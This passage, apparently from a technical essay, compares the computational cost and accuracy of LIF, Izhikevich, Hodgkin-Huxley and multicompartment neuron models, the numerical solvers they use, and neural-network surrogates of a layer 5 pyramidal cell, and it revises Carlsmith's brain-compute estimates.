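and averaged it over the run. A perfect match scores 1 on both scales. These are the voltage scores for 100 ms of firing at 70 spikes per second:

| Model and solver | 1 ms | 0.1 ms | 0.01 ms | 0.001 ms |
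|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIF, forward Euler | 0.641 | 0.977 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| LIF, exponential Euler | 0.642 | 0.977 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Izhikevich, forward Euler | 0.737 | 0.777 | 0.957 | 0.997 |
| Izhikevich, Runge-Kutta | 0.583 | 0.857 | 0.986 | 0.999 |
| Hodgkin-Huxley, forward Euler | – | – | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Hodgkin-Huxley, exponential Euler | 0.492 | 0.608 | 0.894 | 0.995 |

The dashes mark steps with no listed result, presumably because the solution diverged. At 0.01 ms, every combination put every spike within the 2 ms tolerance. At 0.1 ms, only the LIF model and the Izhikevich model with Runge-Kutta still did.

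Forward Euler gives the Hodgkin-Huxley model a better voltage trace at 0.01 ms than Runge-Kutta gives the Izhikevich model, the reverse of what their reputations suggest. But Izhikevich's count of 1,200 operations per millisecond for Hodgkin-Huxley assumes a 0.1 ms step, which seems to be too long for forward Euler. Valadez-Godínez and colleagues also plotted a Hodgkin-Huxley run with forward Euler at 0.05 ms, and its lag behind the reference was negligible after a full second. At that step, forward Euler needs about 2,400 operations per millisecond, twice the usual figure.

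To choose settings, they combined the measures into one score, with a weight of a half for computing cost, a quarter for spike timing and an eighth for the voltage. On average, every model did best with a time step of 0.01 ms. The best solver was exponential Euler for the LIF model, Runge-Kutta for the Izhikevich model and forward Euler for Hodgkin-Huxley. With these settings, Hodgkin-Huxley took only 24 to 40% more computing time than the Izhikevich model, whereas the 2004 counts imply 92 times as much. Hodgkin-Huxley got the highest combined score and the Izhikevich model the lowest.

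That ranking is weak because the average scores differ so little, running from 0.8664 to 0.8721 out of a possible 0.875. The cost part of the score compares each run with the same model's own reference, which takes hundreds of times longer than any sensible setting, so even a large increase in run time barely changes the score. Reducing the Izhikevich model's time step from 0.1 to 0.01 ms with Runge-Kutta makes it take ten times as long but lowers its cost score only from 0.9991 to 0.9915. Yet at 0.1 ms it already had every spike at the right time over 100 ms. For someone who cares only about spikes, 0.1 ms would be enough, and Hodgkin-Huxley at 0.01 ms would take about 14 times as long as the Izhikevich model at that step.

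The timings also come from Python, an interpreted language that adds overhead to every operation. With the same step and solver, a Hodgkin-Huxley update took 3.6 times as long as an Izhikevich update, although it has nine times as many operations by Izhikevich's counting rules. In Python, an exponential probably takes little longer than an addition. Counting each exponential as one operation would lower the ratio of operations to about five, closer to the measured 3.6. The gap in speed between the two models would probably be wider in compiled code.

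The length of the run affected accuracy more than the firing rate did, because timing errors build up. As runs lengthened from 10 to 1,000 ms, the voltage score fell by 2 to 10% for the LIF model and by 5 to 9% for the Izhikevich model. For Hodgkin-Huxley without tables, it rose very slightly at 70 spikes per second and fell by 3 to 6% at the higher rates. Computing time grew in proportion to the length of the run and hardly changed with the firing rate, as expected of a program that updates every neuron at every step.

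*On the accuracy and computational cost of spiking neuron implementation* (2020), by the same three authors, added randomly varying input, which raised both the error and the cost. They concluded that Hodgkin-Huxley without tables is the most accurate model and computationally inexpensive, and that the Izhikevich model is the most expensive. They again scored cost on a normalised scale, so I would not read "inexpensive" as fewer operations. In their own 2017 timings, Hodgkin-Huxley was the slowest. Their case against the Izhikevich model's accuracy is much stronger than their case against its cost.

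### Errors at the reset

Exponential Euler solves the LIF equation exactly when the input is constant, yet in the table it is no more accurate than forward Euler. Almost all of the LIF model's error must therefore come from the reset. The voltage crosses the threshold between two updates, but the program detects the crossing only at the next update. Each spike can be up to a full step late, and the next cycle starts late as well, so the delays add up.

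With a 1 ms step, seven spikes accumulate a delay of about 3.5 ms if the average delay is half a step, which is more than the 2 ms tolerance. In the 100 ms runs with this step, the LIF neuron fired six times instead of seven. With a 0.1 ms step, the neuron would have to fire at 70 spikes per second for a second to fall 3.5 ms behind.

The reset causes larger errors in the Izhikevich model because both of its variables jump, and the error in one feeds into the other. For smooth equations, a tenfold shorter step should cut the error of fourth-order Runge-Kutta by a factor of about 10,000. In the table, the shortfall from a perfect voltage score shrinks only about 13-fold between 0.01 and 0.001 ms. Most of the better solver's extra arithmetic is wasted because it cannot reduce the error from the reset. *Probabilistic solvers enable a straight-forward exploration of numerical uncertainty in neuroscience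 models* notes that programs typically apply the Izhikevich reset one step after the threshold crossing, so the length of the step becomes part of the model.

Networks have the same sensitivity. *Critical synchronization and 1/f noise in inhibitory/excitatory rich-club neural networks* describes a study by Pauli and colleagues in which the behaviour of an Izhikevich network changed when they shortened the step from 1 to 0.1 ms. To recover the original behaviour, they had to strengthen the synapses until the average firing rate matched again. The developers of *sPyNNaker*, which runs neuron models on the SpiNNaker machine in Manchester, chose a second-order midpoint solver for the Izhikevich model as a compromise between speed and accuracy. It evaluates the equations twice per step.

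A network of LIF neurons can need much shorter time steps than a single LIF neuron, and so more computation than the table suggests. In 1998 Hansel, Mato and colleagues showed that simulations of large LIF networks using forward Euler or second-order Runge-Kutta reproduce synchrony correctly only with very small steps. These simulations place spikes only at time steps, so neurons that should fire slightly apart fire in the same step and their effects arrive together. This error does the most harm in studies of synchrony. One remedy is to interpolate between the voltages before and after the threshold crossing to estimate the spike time, then correct the reset to match. This takes a few operations per spike and allows a longer step.

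Interpolation does not help with the order of events inside a step. Sun and colleagues point out that the first few spikes in a long step can change whether other neurons fire later in the same step. A program that delivers all spikes at the end of the step can therefore simulate a strongly connected network very inaccurately. They sort the spikes by time and recompute the later ones until the result stops changing. The neuron and synapse terms in compute estimates usually leave out this extra computation.

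Between spikes, the LIF model needs no approximation at all. With a constant input I, membrane resistance R and time constant τ (the time the voltage takes to lose about 63% of its distance from rest), the exact update over a step of length Δ is:

new V = k × V + (1 − k) × R × I, where k = e^(−Δ/τ)

The program computes k once, before the simulation starts. With a time constant of 10 ms and a step of 1 ms, forward Euler multiplies the voltage by 0.9 at each step, while the exact factor is 0.905. After 10 ms without input, Euler's voltage is about 5% too low. The exact update needs no more operations, so there is little reason not to use it. It also works when the synaptic currents decay over time, because the system is still linear and one fixed matrix advances it. However, the program still checks the threshold only at each step, so it misses a spike if the voltage rises above the threshold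 and falls back between two steps.

Heittmann, Psychou and colleagues (2022), in *Simulating the Cortical Microcircuit Significantly Faster Than Real Time*, used exact integration to simulate a network of about 80,000 LIF neurons and 300 million synapses on a machine built from reconfigurable chips. The simulation ran four times faster than real time. Switching to the Izhikevich model and another non-linear model, with solvers that require more computation, reduced the speed by at most a few percent, because communication between the chips was the bottleneck.

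### Why the Hodgkin-Huxley spike forces short steps

The Hodgkin-Huxley model has no reset and so none of these errors, but its spikes are hard to simulate. The voltage moves towards a target value that depends on which channels are open, at a rate equal to the membrane's total conductance divided by its capacitance. With the standard parameters, the total conductance at rest is about 0.7 mS/cm² and the capacitance is 1 µF/cm², so the voltage takes about 1.5 ms to settle. Once the voltage passes roughly −50 mV, the m gates open and sodium flows in. Near the top of the spike, the sodium conductance reaches about 30 mS/cm² and the settling time drops to about 0.03 ms.

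Forward Euler moves the voltage by the step times its rate of change at the start of the step. If the step is longer than the settling time, the voltage overshoots its target. If it is more than twice as long, each overshoot is larger than the last and the solution diverges. The limit is therefore around 0.06 ms, which fits the runs in which 0.05 ms worked and 0.1 ms failed. Equations that limit the step in this way are called stiff. The limit applies even when the shape of the spike doesn't matter, because one unstable spike makes the rest of the run unusable.

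A spike and its recovery last about 3 ms, according to Sun and colleagues. A neuron that fires once a second therefore needs short time steps only about 0.3% of the time, but a fixed-step program uses them throughout.

Using short steps only during spikes would save little computation in a large network where all neurons share the same step. Griffin, Jungpaibul and colleagues (2025) argue in *Bypassing Fast Time Scales of the Hodgkin-Huxley Neuron Model* that some neuron is nearly always spiking, so the shared step would nearly always be short. They add that more processors cannot help much, because a program can divide the neurons among processors but has to compute the time steps in order. The problem is smaller if each neuron has its own step. *Design Fast Algorithms For Hodgkin-Huxley Neuronal Networks* (2021) uses the fact that neurons do not affect each other between spikes, so a program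 can advance each one with a different step or even a different method.

### Ways to lengthen the step

Exponential time differencing, the family to which exponential Euler belongs, removes the overshoot. *Exponential Time Differencing Algorithm for Pulse-Coupled Hodgkin-Huxley Neural Networks* splits each equation into a fast linear part, which it solves exactly, and a remainder. For the n gate, the simplest version holds the two rates constant during the step, which gives:

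new n = n∞ + (n − n∞) × e^(−(αn + βn)Δ), where n∞ = αn / (αn + βn)

The gate n approaches n∞ without passing it, however long the step is. The m and h gates work the same way, and so does the voltage, with the total conductance in place of the rates. This method takes four more exponentials per step, which raises the count from 120 operations to about 160 by Izhikevich's rules.

Börgers and Nectow (2013), in *Exponential time differencing for hodgkin-huxley-like ODEs*, found that such methods remain stable with steps of about 1 ms, which are far too long to follow the rise of the spike. In the runs by Valadez-Godínez and colleagues, exponential Euler remained stable but was inaccurate, producing seven spikes instead of eight at 0.1 ms and only five at 1 ms. Second-order versions do much better. *Design Efficient Exponential Time Differencing method For Hodgkin-Huxley Neural Networks* (2019)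 reports accurate voltage traces with steps ten times longer than second-order Runge-Kutta allows and more than ten times the efficiency. The 2021 work on fast algorithms reports a best stable speed-up of eight times for this kind of method.

Another approach is to avoid solving the equations during a spike. Sun and colleagues compute a library of spikes in advance at high resolution. When a neuron reaches the threshold, the program stops solving its equations, looks up the matching trajectory, and resumes after the spike with the right values for the voltage and the gates. This also allows steps ten times longer, and the best speed-up reported in the 2021 work is ten times. The method aims to preserve a network's statistics, not each neuron's trace. *Predicting Spike Features of Hodgkin-Huxley-Type Neurons With Simple Artificial Neural Network* objects that the method loses the relative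 timing of spikes and that its developers tested it only on the classic model.

Griffin and colleagues, at the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory, replaced the library with four constants. When the voltage passes −35 mV, the program records a spike and sets V to −77 mV, m to 0, h to −0.27 and n to 1.08. The potassium current is zero at −77 mV, and the sodium current is zero because m is 0. The voltage therefore stays low for a while, and h and n drift back towards normal at a nearly constant rate, whatever the input. Griffin and colleagues tuned the reset values of h and n by hand so that the model matched the original's response to one step of current. Both values lie outside the range from 0 to 1, so they can't be probabilities that a gate is open, and they serve only to make the recovery take the right amount of time.

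For five different input currents, the altered model reproduced the original's spike times and its voltage between spikes almost exactly. The steepest voltage change was 3.3 to 3.5 times smaller. The paper uses this reduction as a stand-in for lower stiffness. It does not establish a speed-up, because the model was not timed or tested with longer steps. The tests covered single neurons for at most 50 ms.

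The Parker-Sochacki method lengthens the step by a different route. It writes the solution within a step as a power series in time, v0 + v1t + v2t² and so on, and finds each coefficient from the ones before it. For the Izhikevich model with constant input, v1 is just the right-hand side of the voltage equation at the start of the step. The next coefficient follows from:

2 × v2 = 0.08 × v0 × v1 + 5 × v1 − u1

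The program adds terms until they become negligible, so the user can choose the accuracy without shortening the step. The series also gives the voltage at every instant, which makes it easy to find when the voltage crosses threshold. The method originally handled only polynomial equations. Stewart and Bair (2009), in *Spiking neural network simulation*, added division and powers so that it could also handle a Hodgkin-Huxley type of neuron, and got a better trade-off between speed and accuracy than with Runge-Kutta.

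Unlike these methods, lookup tables leave the time step unchanged and reduce the computation in each update. How much they help depends on the program. In the Python tests, tables with an entry every 1 mV cut the time of a 100 ms Hodgkin-Huxley run by about a quarter, whereas others report a tenfold gain. They slowed a 10 ms run because the program has to fill the tables first. Valadez-Godínez and colleagues recommended tables in 2017, but in the 2020 study tables made the model less accurate and increased its computation.

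### What is left of the 2004 ratios

The 2017 runs are detailed enough to redo Izhikevich's comparison at equal accuracy. The table below uses the tested setting that met each standard with the fewest operations over 100 ms at 70 spikes per second. It lists operations per simulated millisecond, calculated by multiplying the number of steps by the operations per step under Izhikevich's counting rules.

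| Model | Every spike within 2 ms | Voltage score of at least 0.99 | 2004 count |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIF | 50 (Euler, 0.1 ms) | 500 (Euler, 0.01 ms) | 5 |
| Izhikevich | 650 (Runge-Kutta, 0.1 ms) | 14,000 (Euler, 0.001 ms) | 13 |
| Hodgkin-Huxley | 2,400 (Euler, 0.05 ms) | 12,000 (Euler, 0.01 ms) | 1,200 |

The LIF model still needs by far the fewest operations, but Hodgkin-Huxley now takes 24 to 48 times as many, down from 240. The Izhikevich model, which had been nearly level with the LIF model, now takes 13 to 28 times as many operations as the LIF model. The ratio between Hodgkin-Huxley and the Izhikevich model falls from 92 to about 4 if only the spikes matter, and the difference disappears if the voltage has to be right.

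The steps in these tests were mostly ten times apart, so the entries are rough. The Izhikevich model's error shrinks nearly in proportion to the step, so the model would probably meet the stricter standard at a step of around 0.0025 ms, taking 5,000 to 6,000 operations. I would not rank it against Hodgkin-Huxley, because their operation counts are close and Hodgkin-Huxley might also meet that standard with a somewhat longer step.

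A bigger reservation is that these neurons fired 70 times a second, while the average neuron in the cortex probably fires about once a second or less. At that rate, errors from each reset would build up far more slowly, and the LIF and Izhikevich models could use longer steps. Hodgkin-Huxley with forward Euler could not, because a single spike is enough to make it fail at a step of 0.1 ms. Some of the old gap between Hodgkin-Huxley and the simpler models therefore returns when most neurons are quiet. With steps of 0.1 ms, which Pauli and colleagues' result suggests for networks, the Izhikevich model takes about 140 operations per millisecond with forward Euler, a seventeenth of the 2,400 for Hodgkin-Huxley.

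## Adding dendrites: multicompartment models and their substitutes

The Hodgkin-Huxley model needs about 2,400 operations per millisecond, the most of any model so far. But it is still a point model, so it cannot show how a signal that arrives far out on a dendrite shrinks on its way to the cell body.

The standard example of a cell whose dendrites matter is the thick-tufted pyramidal cell in layer 5 of the cortex, a large excitatory neuron whose main (apical) dendrite reaches up through all six layers. *Models of Neocortical Layer 5b Pyramidal Cells* (Hay, Hill and colleagues, 2011) presents a detailed model of this cell that researchers still run, for instance in *Predicting neural responses to intra- and extra-cranial electric brain stimulation*. Sodium spikes start near the cell body, and slower calcium spikes, which last about 37 ms, start roughly 600 to 1,000 µm up the apical dendrite.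 When a spike travels back up from the cell body and arrives in this upper region within a few milliseconds of an input there, it can set off a calcium spike, which makes the cell body fire two more spikes. A point model has no separate dendritic site where a calcium spike could start.

### Cutting the cell into pieces

The pieces in a multicompartment model are short cylinders, typically tens of micrometres long. Each one works like a small Hodgkin-Huxley neuron, plus a current from its neighbours:

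C dV/dt = −(channel currents) − (synaptic currents) + sum over neighbours of G × (neighbour's V − V)

G depends on the thickness and length of the pieces and on how well the fluid inside the branch conducts.

Electrical coupling between neighbouring compartments makes the equations stiff. Hay and colleagues use a resistivity of 100 Ω·cm for the fluid inside the cell and a capacitance of 2 µF/cm² for the dendrites. With those values, two neighbouring compartments 2 µm thick and 20 µm long even out their voltages in about 0.01 ms. Forward Euler would be unstable with steps longer than about 0.008 ms, and halving the length of the compartments would cut that limit to a quarter.

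Simulators avoid the limit by calculating the currents from the voltages at the end of the step. This is stable at any step length, but each new voltage depends on its neighbours' new voltages, so the program has to solve one equation per compartment simultaneously. For 200 compartments linked in an arbitrary pattern, the textbook method would take about 5 million operations per step.

A dendrite is a tree, which makes its voltages far easier to solve for. A compartment at the tip of a branch has only one neighbour, so the program can write the tip's voltage in terms of the neighbour's and remove the tip from the problem. It repeats this inwards until only the cell body is left, then works back outwards to fill in the other voltages. The work grows in proportion to the number of compartments, at about eight operations each, so 200 compartments take about 1,600 operations.

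### The cost formula

The rest of the arithmetic can be counted with Izhikevich's rules, which count each exponential as ten operations. The gates use the exponential update, which stays stable at long time steps.

| Part of one time step | Operations |
|---|---|
| One gate: its two voltage-dependent rates | 27 |
| One gate: the exponential update | 16 |
| One type of channel: its conductance and current | 6 |
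| One compartment: setting up and solving for the voltage | 11 |
| One excitatory synapse with AMPA and NMDA receptors | 30 |
| One inhibitory synapse | 8 |

AMPA and NMDA receptors are the two main kinds of channel at excitatory synapses. NMDA receptors need more arithmetic because their conductance depends on the local voltage, through another exponential. Put together:

operations per ms = steps per ms × [N × (43G + 6K + 11) + 30E + 8I]

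N is the number of compartments, each with G gates and K channel types, and E and I are the numbers of excitatory and inhibitory synapses. For a single compartment with the three gates and two channel types of the classic Hodgkin-Huxley model, the bracket comes to 152 operations, close to the 160 found earlier for that model with exponential updates.

Cortical neurons have thousands of synapses, but a program can combine many of them. Synapses of the same type on the same compartment share a voltage, so if their currents also decay at the same rate, one set of variables can hold their sum, and each arriving spike only adds its weight to it. E and I can therefore stay close to the number of compartments, however many synapses the cell has.

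### The layer 5 cell from the bottom up

Hay and colleagues divided each cell into compartments at most 20 µm long and report an average of about 200 per cell. They included ten active currents, seven of which are on the apical dendrite and have ten gates in all. The basal dendrites have one active current with one gate. With a small allowance for tracking calcium, an apical compartment takes about 500 operations per step and a basal one about 60.

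Hay and colleagues stimulated the cell by injecting current, so the synapses come from *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks* (Beniaguev, Segev and London, 2020), which drove the same cell through 1,278 inputs. A time step of 0.025 ms is sensible because *Metabolic Cost of Dendritic Ca2+ Action Potentials in Layer 5 Pyramidal Neurons* used it for another model of this type of cell in NEURON, the simulator Hay and colleagues also used.

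The count of 200 compartments looks low. At no more than 20 µm each, they would cover at most 4 mm of dendrite, and the dendrites of a cell like this usually total 10 mm or more. The 1,278 inputs are also exactly twice 639, which would fit 639 compartments with one excitatory and one inhibitory input each. The table therefore covers both 200 and 639 compartments, assuming that half the compartments are apical and half the inputs are excitatory.

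| Operations per step | 200 compartments | 640 compartments |
|---|---|---|
| Apical compartments | 50,000 | 160,000 |
| Basal compartments | 6,000 | 19,200 |
| Synapses | 24,300 | 24,300 |
| Total per step | 80,300 | 203,500 |
| Total per ms, at 40 steps | 3.2 million | 8.1 million |

The detailed cell takes between 3 and 8 million operations per millisecond, more than a thousand times as many as a Hodgkin-Huxley point neuron. Channels and synapses account for nearly all of these operations, and the linear solve for 2 to 3%. If each exponential took 40 operations, the totals would be two to three times higher. Lookup tables for the rates would lower the totals.

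### A thousandfold gap

Carlsmith tentatively estimates that simulating the same cell takes 1e10 operations per millisecond, more than a thousand times the bottom-up count, and calls the figure very loose. He started from the artificial neural network that Beniaguev and colleagues had trained to imitate the cell. The network takes about 1e7 operations per millisecond, and they had reported that it ran about 2,000 times faster than the detailed model, so he multiplied by roughly 1,000.

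But the ratio of running times equals the ratio of operations only if both programs perform operations at the same speed, and these two almost certainly did not. A neural network consists of large matrix multiplications, which graphics chips do extremely well. The V100, Carlsmith's example of such a chip, can perform about 1e14 operations per second. At a tenth of that speed, the network would need about 2 microseconds per simulated millisecond. NEURON usually runs on an ordinary processor core, which might perform a billion useful operations per second on code full of exponentials, so 5 million operations would take 5 milliseconds. The running times would then differ by a factor of about 2,500, even though the two programs perform roughly similar numbers of operations.

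The fitting runs by Hay and colleagues give an independent check on the figure of 1e10 operations per simulated millisecond. Their evolutionary search for good channel densities tested 1,000 candidate models in each of 500 generations and took two to five days on either 240 or 1,024 processor cores. Even with the larger machine and the longest run, each candidate used less than 900 seconds of core time. Checking a candidate's response to steady currents required three simulations, each covering 2 seconds of simulated time, so a simulated millisecond took at most about 0.15 seconds of core time. At 1e10 operations per simulated millisecond, each core would have had to perform nearly 70 billion operations per second, but the cores of the larger machine, an IBM BlueGene/P, peaked at 3.4 billion.

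Brain estimates should therefore use a figure near 1e7 for this cell instead of 1e10. This correction also lowers the top of Carlsmith's whole-brain range by three orders of magnitude, though he did not rely on that end.

The neuroscientist Erik De Schutter told Carlsmith that greater computing power has made more biophysically realistic models available than the older ones, which assign one voltage to each piece of branch. Models can be made more detailed without any natural limit, so the 1e7 figure for one well-known model is not an upper bound on the computation a model could need.

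### Seven layers for one neuron

Beniaguev and colleagues (*Neuron*, 2021) tested how complex the cell's input-output behaviour is. They fed random spikes into the detailed model, recorded its voltage and spikes, and trained artificial networks to predict both from the inputs alone, millisecond by millisecond. Fully connected networks did not fit well. A convolutional network, which applies the same filters to each stretch of recent input, fit well with seven layers of 128 channels each.

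The voltage predictions had a root-mean-square error of 0.71 mV and explained 94.6% of the variance. For spikes, the network scored an AUC of 0.991, meaning that it rates a randomly chosen millisecond with a spike as likelier to contain one than a randomly chosen millisecond without a spike 99.1% of the time. Guessing at random would score 0.5. AUC makes models of quiet cells look more accurate than they are, though, because these cells are silent in most milliseconds, and false alarms in a small share of those can still outnumber the true spikes.

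Carlsmith worked out the computation, and the lead author told him it looked about right:

| Part of the network | Calculation | Multiply-adds per ms |
|---|---|---|
| First layer | 1,278 inputs × 35 time points × 128 channels | 5.7 million |
| Six further layers | 6 × 128 × 35 × 128 | 3.4 million |
| Total | | 9.2 million |

The total matches the 9.2 million trainable parameters that *Parallel functional architectures within a single dendritic tree* gives for this network. This is expected because the network uses each parameter about once per millisecond. A multiply-add is two FLOPs, so the network needs about 18 million FLOPs per millisecond. Carlsmith rounds this to 1e7 in his table and 2e10 FLOP/s in his text. By the bottom-up count, the surrogate network takes more arithmetic than the cell model it replaces and is faster only because it suits the hardware.

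An NMDA receptor channel opens fully only if the chemical signal has arrived and the voltage around it is already raised. Inputs that arrive close together on one branch therefore strengthen each other, and the response is larger than their sum. When Beniaguev and colleagues removed the NMDA receptors and left only the simpler AMPA receptors on the excitatory side, a network with one hidden layer of 128 units was enough to approximate the neuron.

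However, the number of layers is a poor guide to the amount of computation, because most of the big network's arithmetic is in its first layer. If the one-layer network looked back over the same 35 ms, it would still need 5.7 million multiply-adds per millisecond, about 60% of the total for seven layers. *Parallel functional architectures within a single dendritic tree* notes that the accuracy of the original network nearly levels off at four layers, but dropping the last three would save less than a fifth of the arithmetic. The same paper describes a four-layer network trained on a model with 2,200 synapses at a resolution of 0.2 ms. That network has 31 million parameters and runs five times per millisecond, which takes about 155 million multiply-adds per millisecond, so the finer time resolution added far more arithmetic than the missing layers saved.

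A program could also save the most computation in the first layer, because its inputs are spikes and nearly all are zero at any moment. If each of the 1,278 inputs fired once a second, about 1.3 spikes would arrive per millisecond, and each would require 35 × 128 = 4,480 additions. The first layer would then take about 6,000 operations instead of 11 million FLOPs.

Carlsmith treated the result as suggestive but weak evidence that neurons need so much computation. It came from a single study, unpublished when he wrote, and the network predicted both voltage and spikes very precisely, which the brain's tasks may not require. Beniaguev and colleagues described the size of their network as an upper bound and released their data so that others could look for a smaller one.

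Another reason for caution is that Hay and colleagues deliberately did not fit NMDA spikes, because too little was known about the location and density of the receptors. They wrote that their model could serve as a scaffold for adding the spikes later. NMDA receptors made the cell hard to imitate, but the original fitting did not check their effects against recordings.

### The same cell with 8,000 parameters

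Others soon found a much smaller network. Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues (2023), in *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron*, trained a model on the same data that carries information forward from one millisecond to the next, so it does not have to reread a long window of past input each time. At every step, the version they call Branch-ELM does the following:

1. It keeps a fading trace of each input, with a time constant of 5 ms.
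2. It adds the traces in groups of 100 neighbouring inputs, which gives 45 "branches". The groups overlap, so the 1,278 inputs fill 4,500 places.
3. It passes the 45 sums, together with 20 stored memory values, through a small network with one hidden layer of 40 units.
4. It uses the result to update the memory values, each of which leaks away at its own learned speed, and reads the voltage and the chance of a spike from them.

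This model, with 8,100 parameters, reached an AUC of 0.992 and a voltage error of 0.64 mV, slightly better on both measures than the original network with its 9.2 million parameters. Spieler and colleagues report that it needs 18.27 million FLOPs for a 500 ms sample, or about 37,000 per millisecond.

Most of those operations could also be eliminated. Nearly 30,000 of them update and sum the 4,500 traces. All the traces decay at the same rate, so a program could store only their sum for each branch, decay 45 values instead of 4,500, and add a weight to the sum whenever a spike arrives. The remaining network takes about 3,400 multiply-adds, or roughly 7,000 FLOPs per millisecond with the memory updates. Spieler and colleagues do not report this version, but it is mathematically equivalent.

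| Model of the layer 5 cell | Parameters | FLOPs per ms |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed model, counted from the bottom up | – | 3 to 8 million |
| Seven-layer convolutional network | 9.2 million | 18 million |
| LSTM (a standard recurrent network) | 266,000 | 530,000 |
| ELM without branches | 53,000 | 111,000 |
| Branch-ELM, as reported | 8,100 | 37,000 |
| Branch-ELM, one trace per branch | 8,100 | about 7,000 |

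All the networks in the table have an AUC of at least 0.991, the level the original network reached. The estimate of what it takes to match this cell to that accuracy therefore fell by a factor of about 500 in three years, or about 2,600 with the shortcut. The original figure of 18 million mostly reflected the use of a convolutional network.

A point model is still too simple for this cell. A fitted LIF neuron reached an AUC of only 0.912. Spieler and colleagues found that the ELM needs 10 to 20 memory values and performs much worse without its hidden layer. By comparison, the LIF model has one voltage and the Izhikevich model has two variables. At 7,000 FLOPs per millisecond, the ELM would take about three times as much computation as a Hodgkin-Huxley point neuron with a 0.05 ms step.

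The tests used random inputs to one simulated cell. Hay and colleagues found 899 different sets of channel densities that reproduced the calcium spikes, and densities fitted to one reconstructed cell did not always work for another of the same type. A surrogate that matches one of these models therefore matches only one of several possible approximations of a real neuron. *Ultrafast simulation of large-scale neocortical microcircuitry with biophysically realistic neurons* provides some support for the method, because its different kind of surrogate, a convolutional network joined to an LSTM, also reproduced how NMDA receptors boost inputs that arrive close together.

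Recent work has moved from imitating one cell to building networks out of these units. *Scaling Laws and Tradeoffs in Recurrent Networks of Expressive Neurons* (2026) connects ELM neurons (1,024 in one example) into a recurrent layer in which each neuron has its own parameters and reads a fixed selection of the available signals. *The Computational Value of Sensory-Aligned Receptive Fields Depends on Neuronal Expressivity* (2026) uses the same design to classify spoken digits. Its reference configuration gives each neuron in the main layer five memory values, a quarter of the number needed to imitate the layer 5 cell. These networks are artificial systems trained on tasks, so they help show how useful complex units are but do not measure how complex real neurons are.

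### Models with a few branches

A simpler way to include dendrites is to keep only a few compartments. Naud, Bathellier and Gerstner (2014), in *Spike-timing prediction in cortical neurons with active dendrites*, reduced a layer 5 cell to two compartments, one for the cell body and one for the apical dendrite, each with a pair of non-linear equations. A step takes roughly the arithmetic of two Izhikevich neurons plus the coupling, or tens of operations.

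They tested it on recordings from real cells, with noisy current injected at both places. It predicted 50% of the spikes at the right time by their coincidence measure, or 72% after allowing for how reliably the cell repeats its own spikes. The best models do only a little better, up to 76%, on the easier problem of current injected into the cell body alone. The experiment bypassed the synapses, so it did not test how the finer branches combine their inputs.

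Other reduced models treat each branch as a unit that sums its inputs and passes the result through a non-linear function. *Dendrites and Efficiency* recounts that Poirazi and Mel found in 2003 that predicting a pyramidal cell's output requires a network of at least two layers, one for the branches and one for the cell body. Two layers explained 94% of the variance in a detailed model's firing, compared with 82% for one layer. In a 2018 study that Carlsmith lists, a model with one non-linear step for the entire dendrite predicted a simulated cell's voltage with more than 90% accuracy.

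These tests were less demanding than those of Beniaguev and colleagues, because Poirazi and Mel predicted average firing rates rather than the timing of each spike. Still, several experts told Carlsmith that a few extra units per neuron would probably be enough, and one recalled an estimate of around five.

### The tree-structure argument

Dario Amodei, who advised on Carlsmith's investigation, suggested a general reason why dendrites should not add much computation. If each branch sums some of the neuron's inputs and applies a non-linear function to the sum, there can't be more of these functions than inputs, because branches only merge on the way to the cell body.

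Carlsmith illustrates this with a neuron that has 1,000 inputs, counting one FLOP per addition and ten per non-linear function. A point model takes 1,000 additions and one function, for 1,010 FLOPs. Now divide the inputs among ten branches of 100 each:

10 × (100 + 10) + 10 + 10 = 1,120 FLOPs

The last two terms add up the ten branches and apply the final function at the cell body. The branches add only 11% to the total. Each extra branch takes 11 FLOPs, so even a separate branch for every input would raise the total only about elevenfold.

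The argument fails if every branch can receive every input, as in an ordinary artificial network, or if the functions take a lot of computation. Dendritic spikes that travel back along the branches also complicate it. Most of the experts Carlsmith asked were sympathetic to the argument, though Shaul Druckmann was not convinced.

The Branch-ELM results partly support it. Summing neighbouring inputs before any non-linear step did not reduce accuracy, so inputs within a branch seem to combine almost linearly. However, the next stage connects all 45 branch sums to all 40 hidden units, which a tree would not allow. At 11 FLOPs per branch, a strict tree with 45 branches would take about 500 FLOPs per step, but nobody has shown that such a tree matches the layer 5 cell.

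A bigger problem for brain estimates is the starting point of 1,010 FLOPs. It assumes that the program already performs an addition for every input at every time step. The synapse term in Carlsmith's own formula counts additions only when a spike arrives. If each of the 1,000 inputs fires once a second, one spike arrives per millisecond on average, and the comparison changes:

| Branches | FLOPs per ms, adding every input at every step | FLOPs per ms, adding only arriving spikes |
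|---|---|---|
| None | 1,010 | 11 |
| 10 | 1,120 | 121 |
| 100 | 2,110 | 1,111 |

Carlsmith notes that a hundred branches double the total under the first assumption and multiply it by a hundred under the second. A program could skip branches that have had no recent input, but currents through NMDA receptors last tens of milliseconds, so dozens of branches would usually still be active.

Each branch adds 11 FLOPs per step in both columns, so the added computation is proportional to the number of branches. According to the review *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons*, models of human pyramidal cells from layers 2 and 3 can generate about 25 independent NMDA spikes at once, compared with 14 in the rat. If each of these counts as one branch, the human cell needs about 275 extra FLOPs per step and the rat cell about 154.

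The same review also describes a calcium spike in the apical dendrite of human neurons that appears when either of two inputs is active but not when both are, because the spike is largest for a stimulus that just reaches the threshold and shrinks for stronger ones. A single artificial unit with an ordinary threshold can't compute this function, known as exclusive or. A simulation can compute it with a differently shaped function on one branch, for about the same ten FLOPs. A neuron can therefore be much more capable than a point model without needing much more arithmetic, provided that the simulation only has to reproduce what its branches compute. If the simulation instead models the human cell's channels piece by piece, the amount of arithmetic grows with the length of the dendrites.

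## Choosing how much detail is enough

The models described so far take between five and several million operations to simulate one neuron for one millisecond. These counts don't show which model an estimate should use, but experiments can narrow the choice. Researchers have compared the spikes of simple models with those of real neurons. They have also replaced the detailed neurons in a simulated network with simple ones to see what changed, and built networks of simple neurons that reproduce an animal's behaviour or perform tasks.

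### Predicting a real neuron's spikes

A neuron given the same input twice does not fire at exactly the same times, so no model can predict every spike. A fair standard is whether the model's spikes match the neuron's as closely as the neuron's responses to repeated input match each other. Teeter, Iyer and colleagues (2018), in *Generalized leaky integrate-and-fire models classify multiple neuron types*, applied this standard to 645 cells from mouse visual cortex, which the Allen Institute had recorded in tissue outside the body. The experimenters injected 3-second stretches of noisy current into each cell body and repeated them at least twice.

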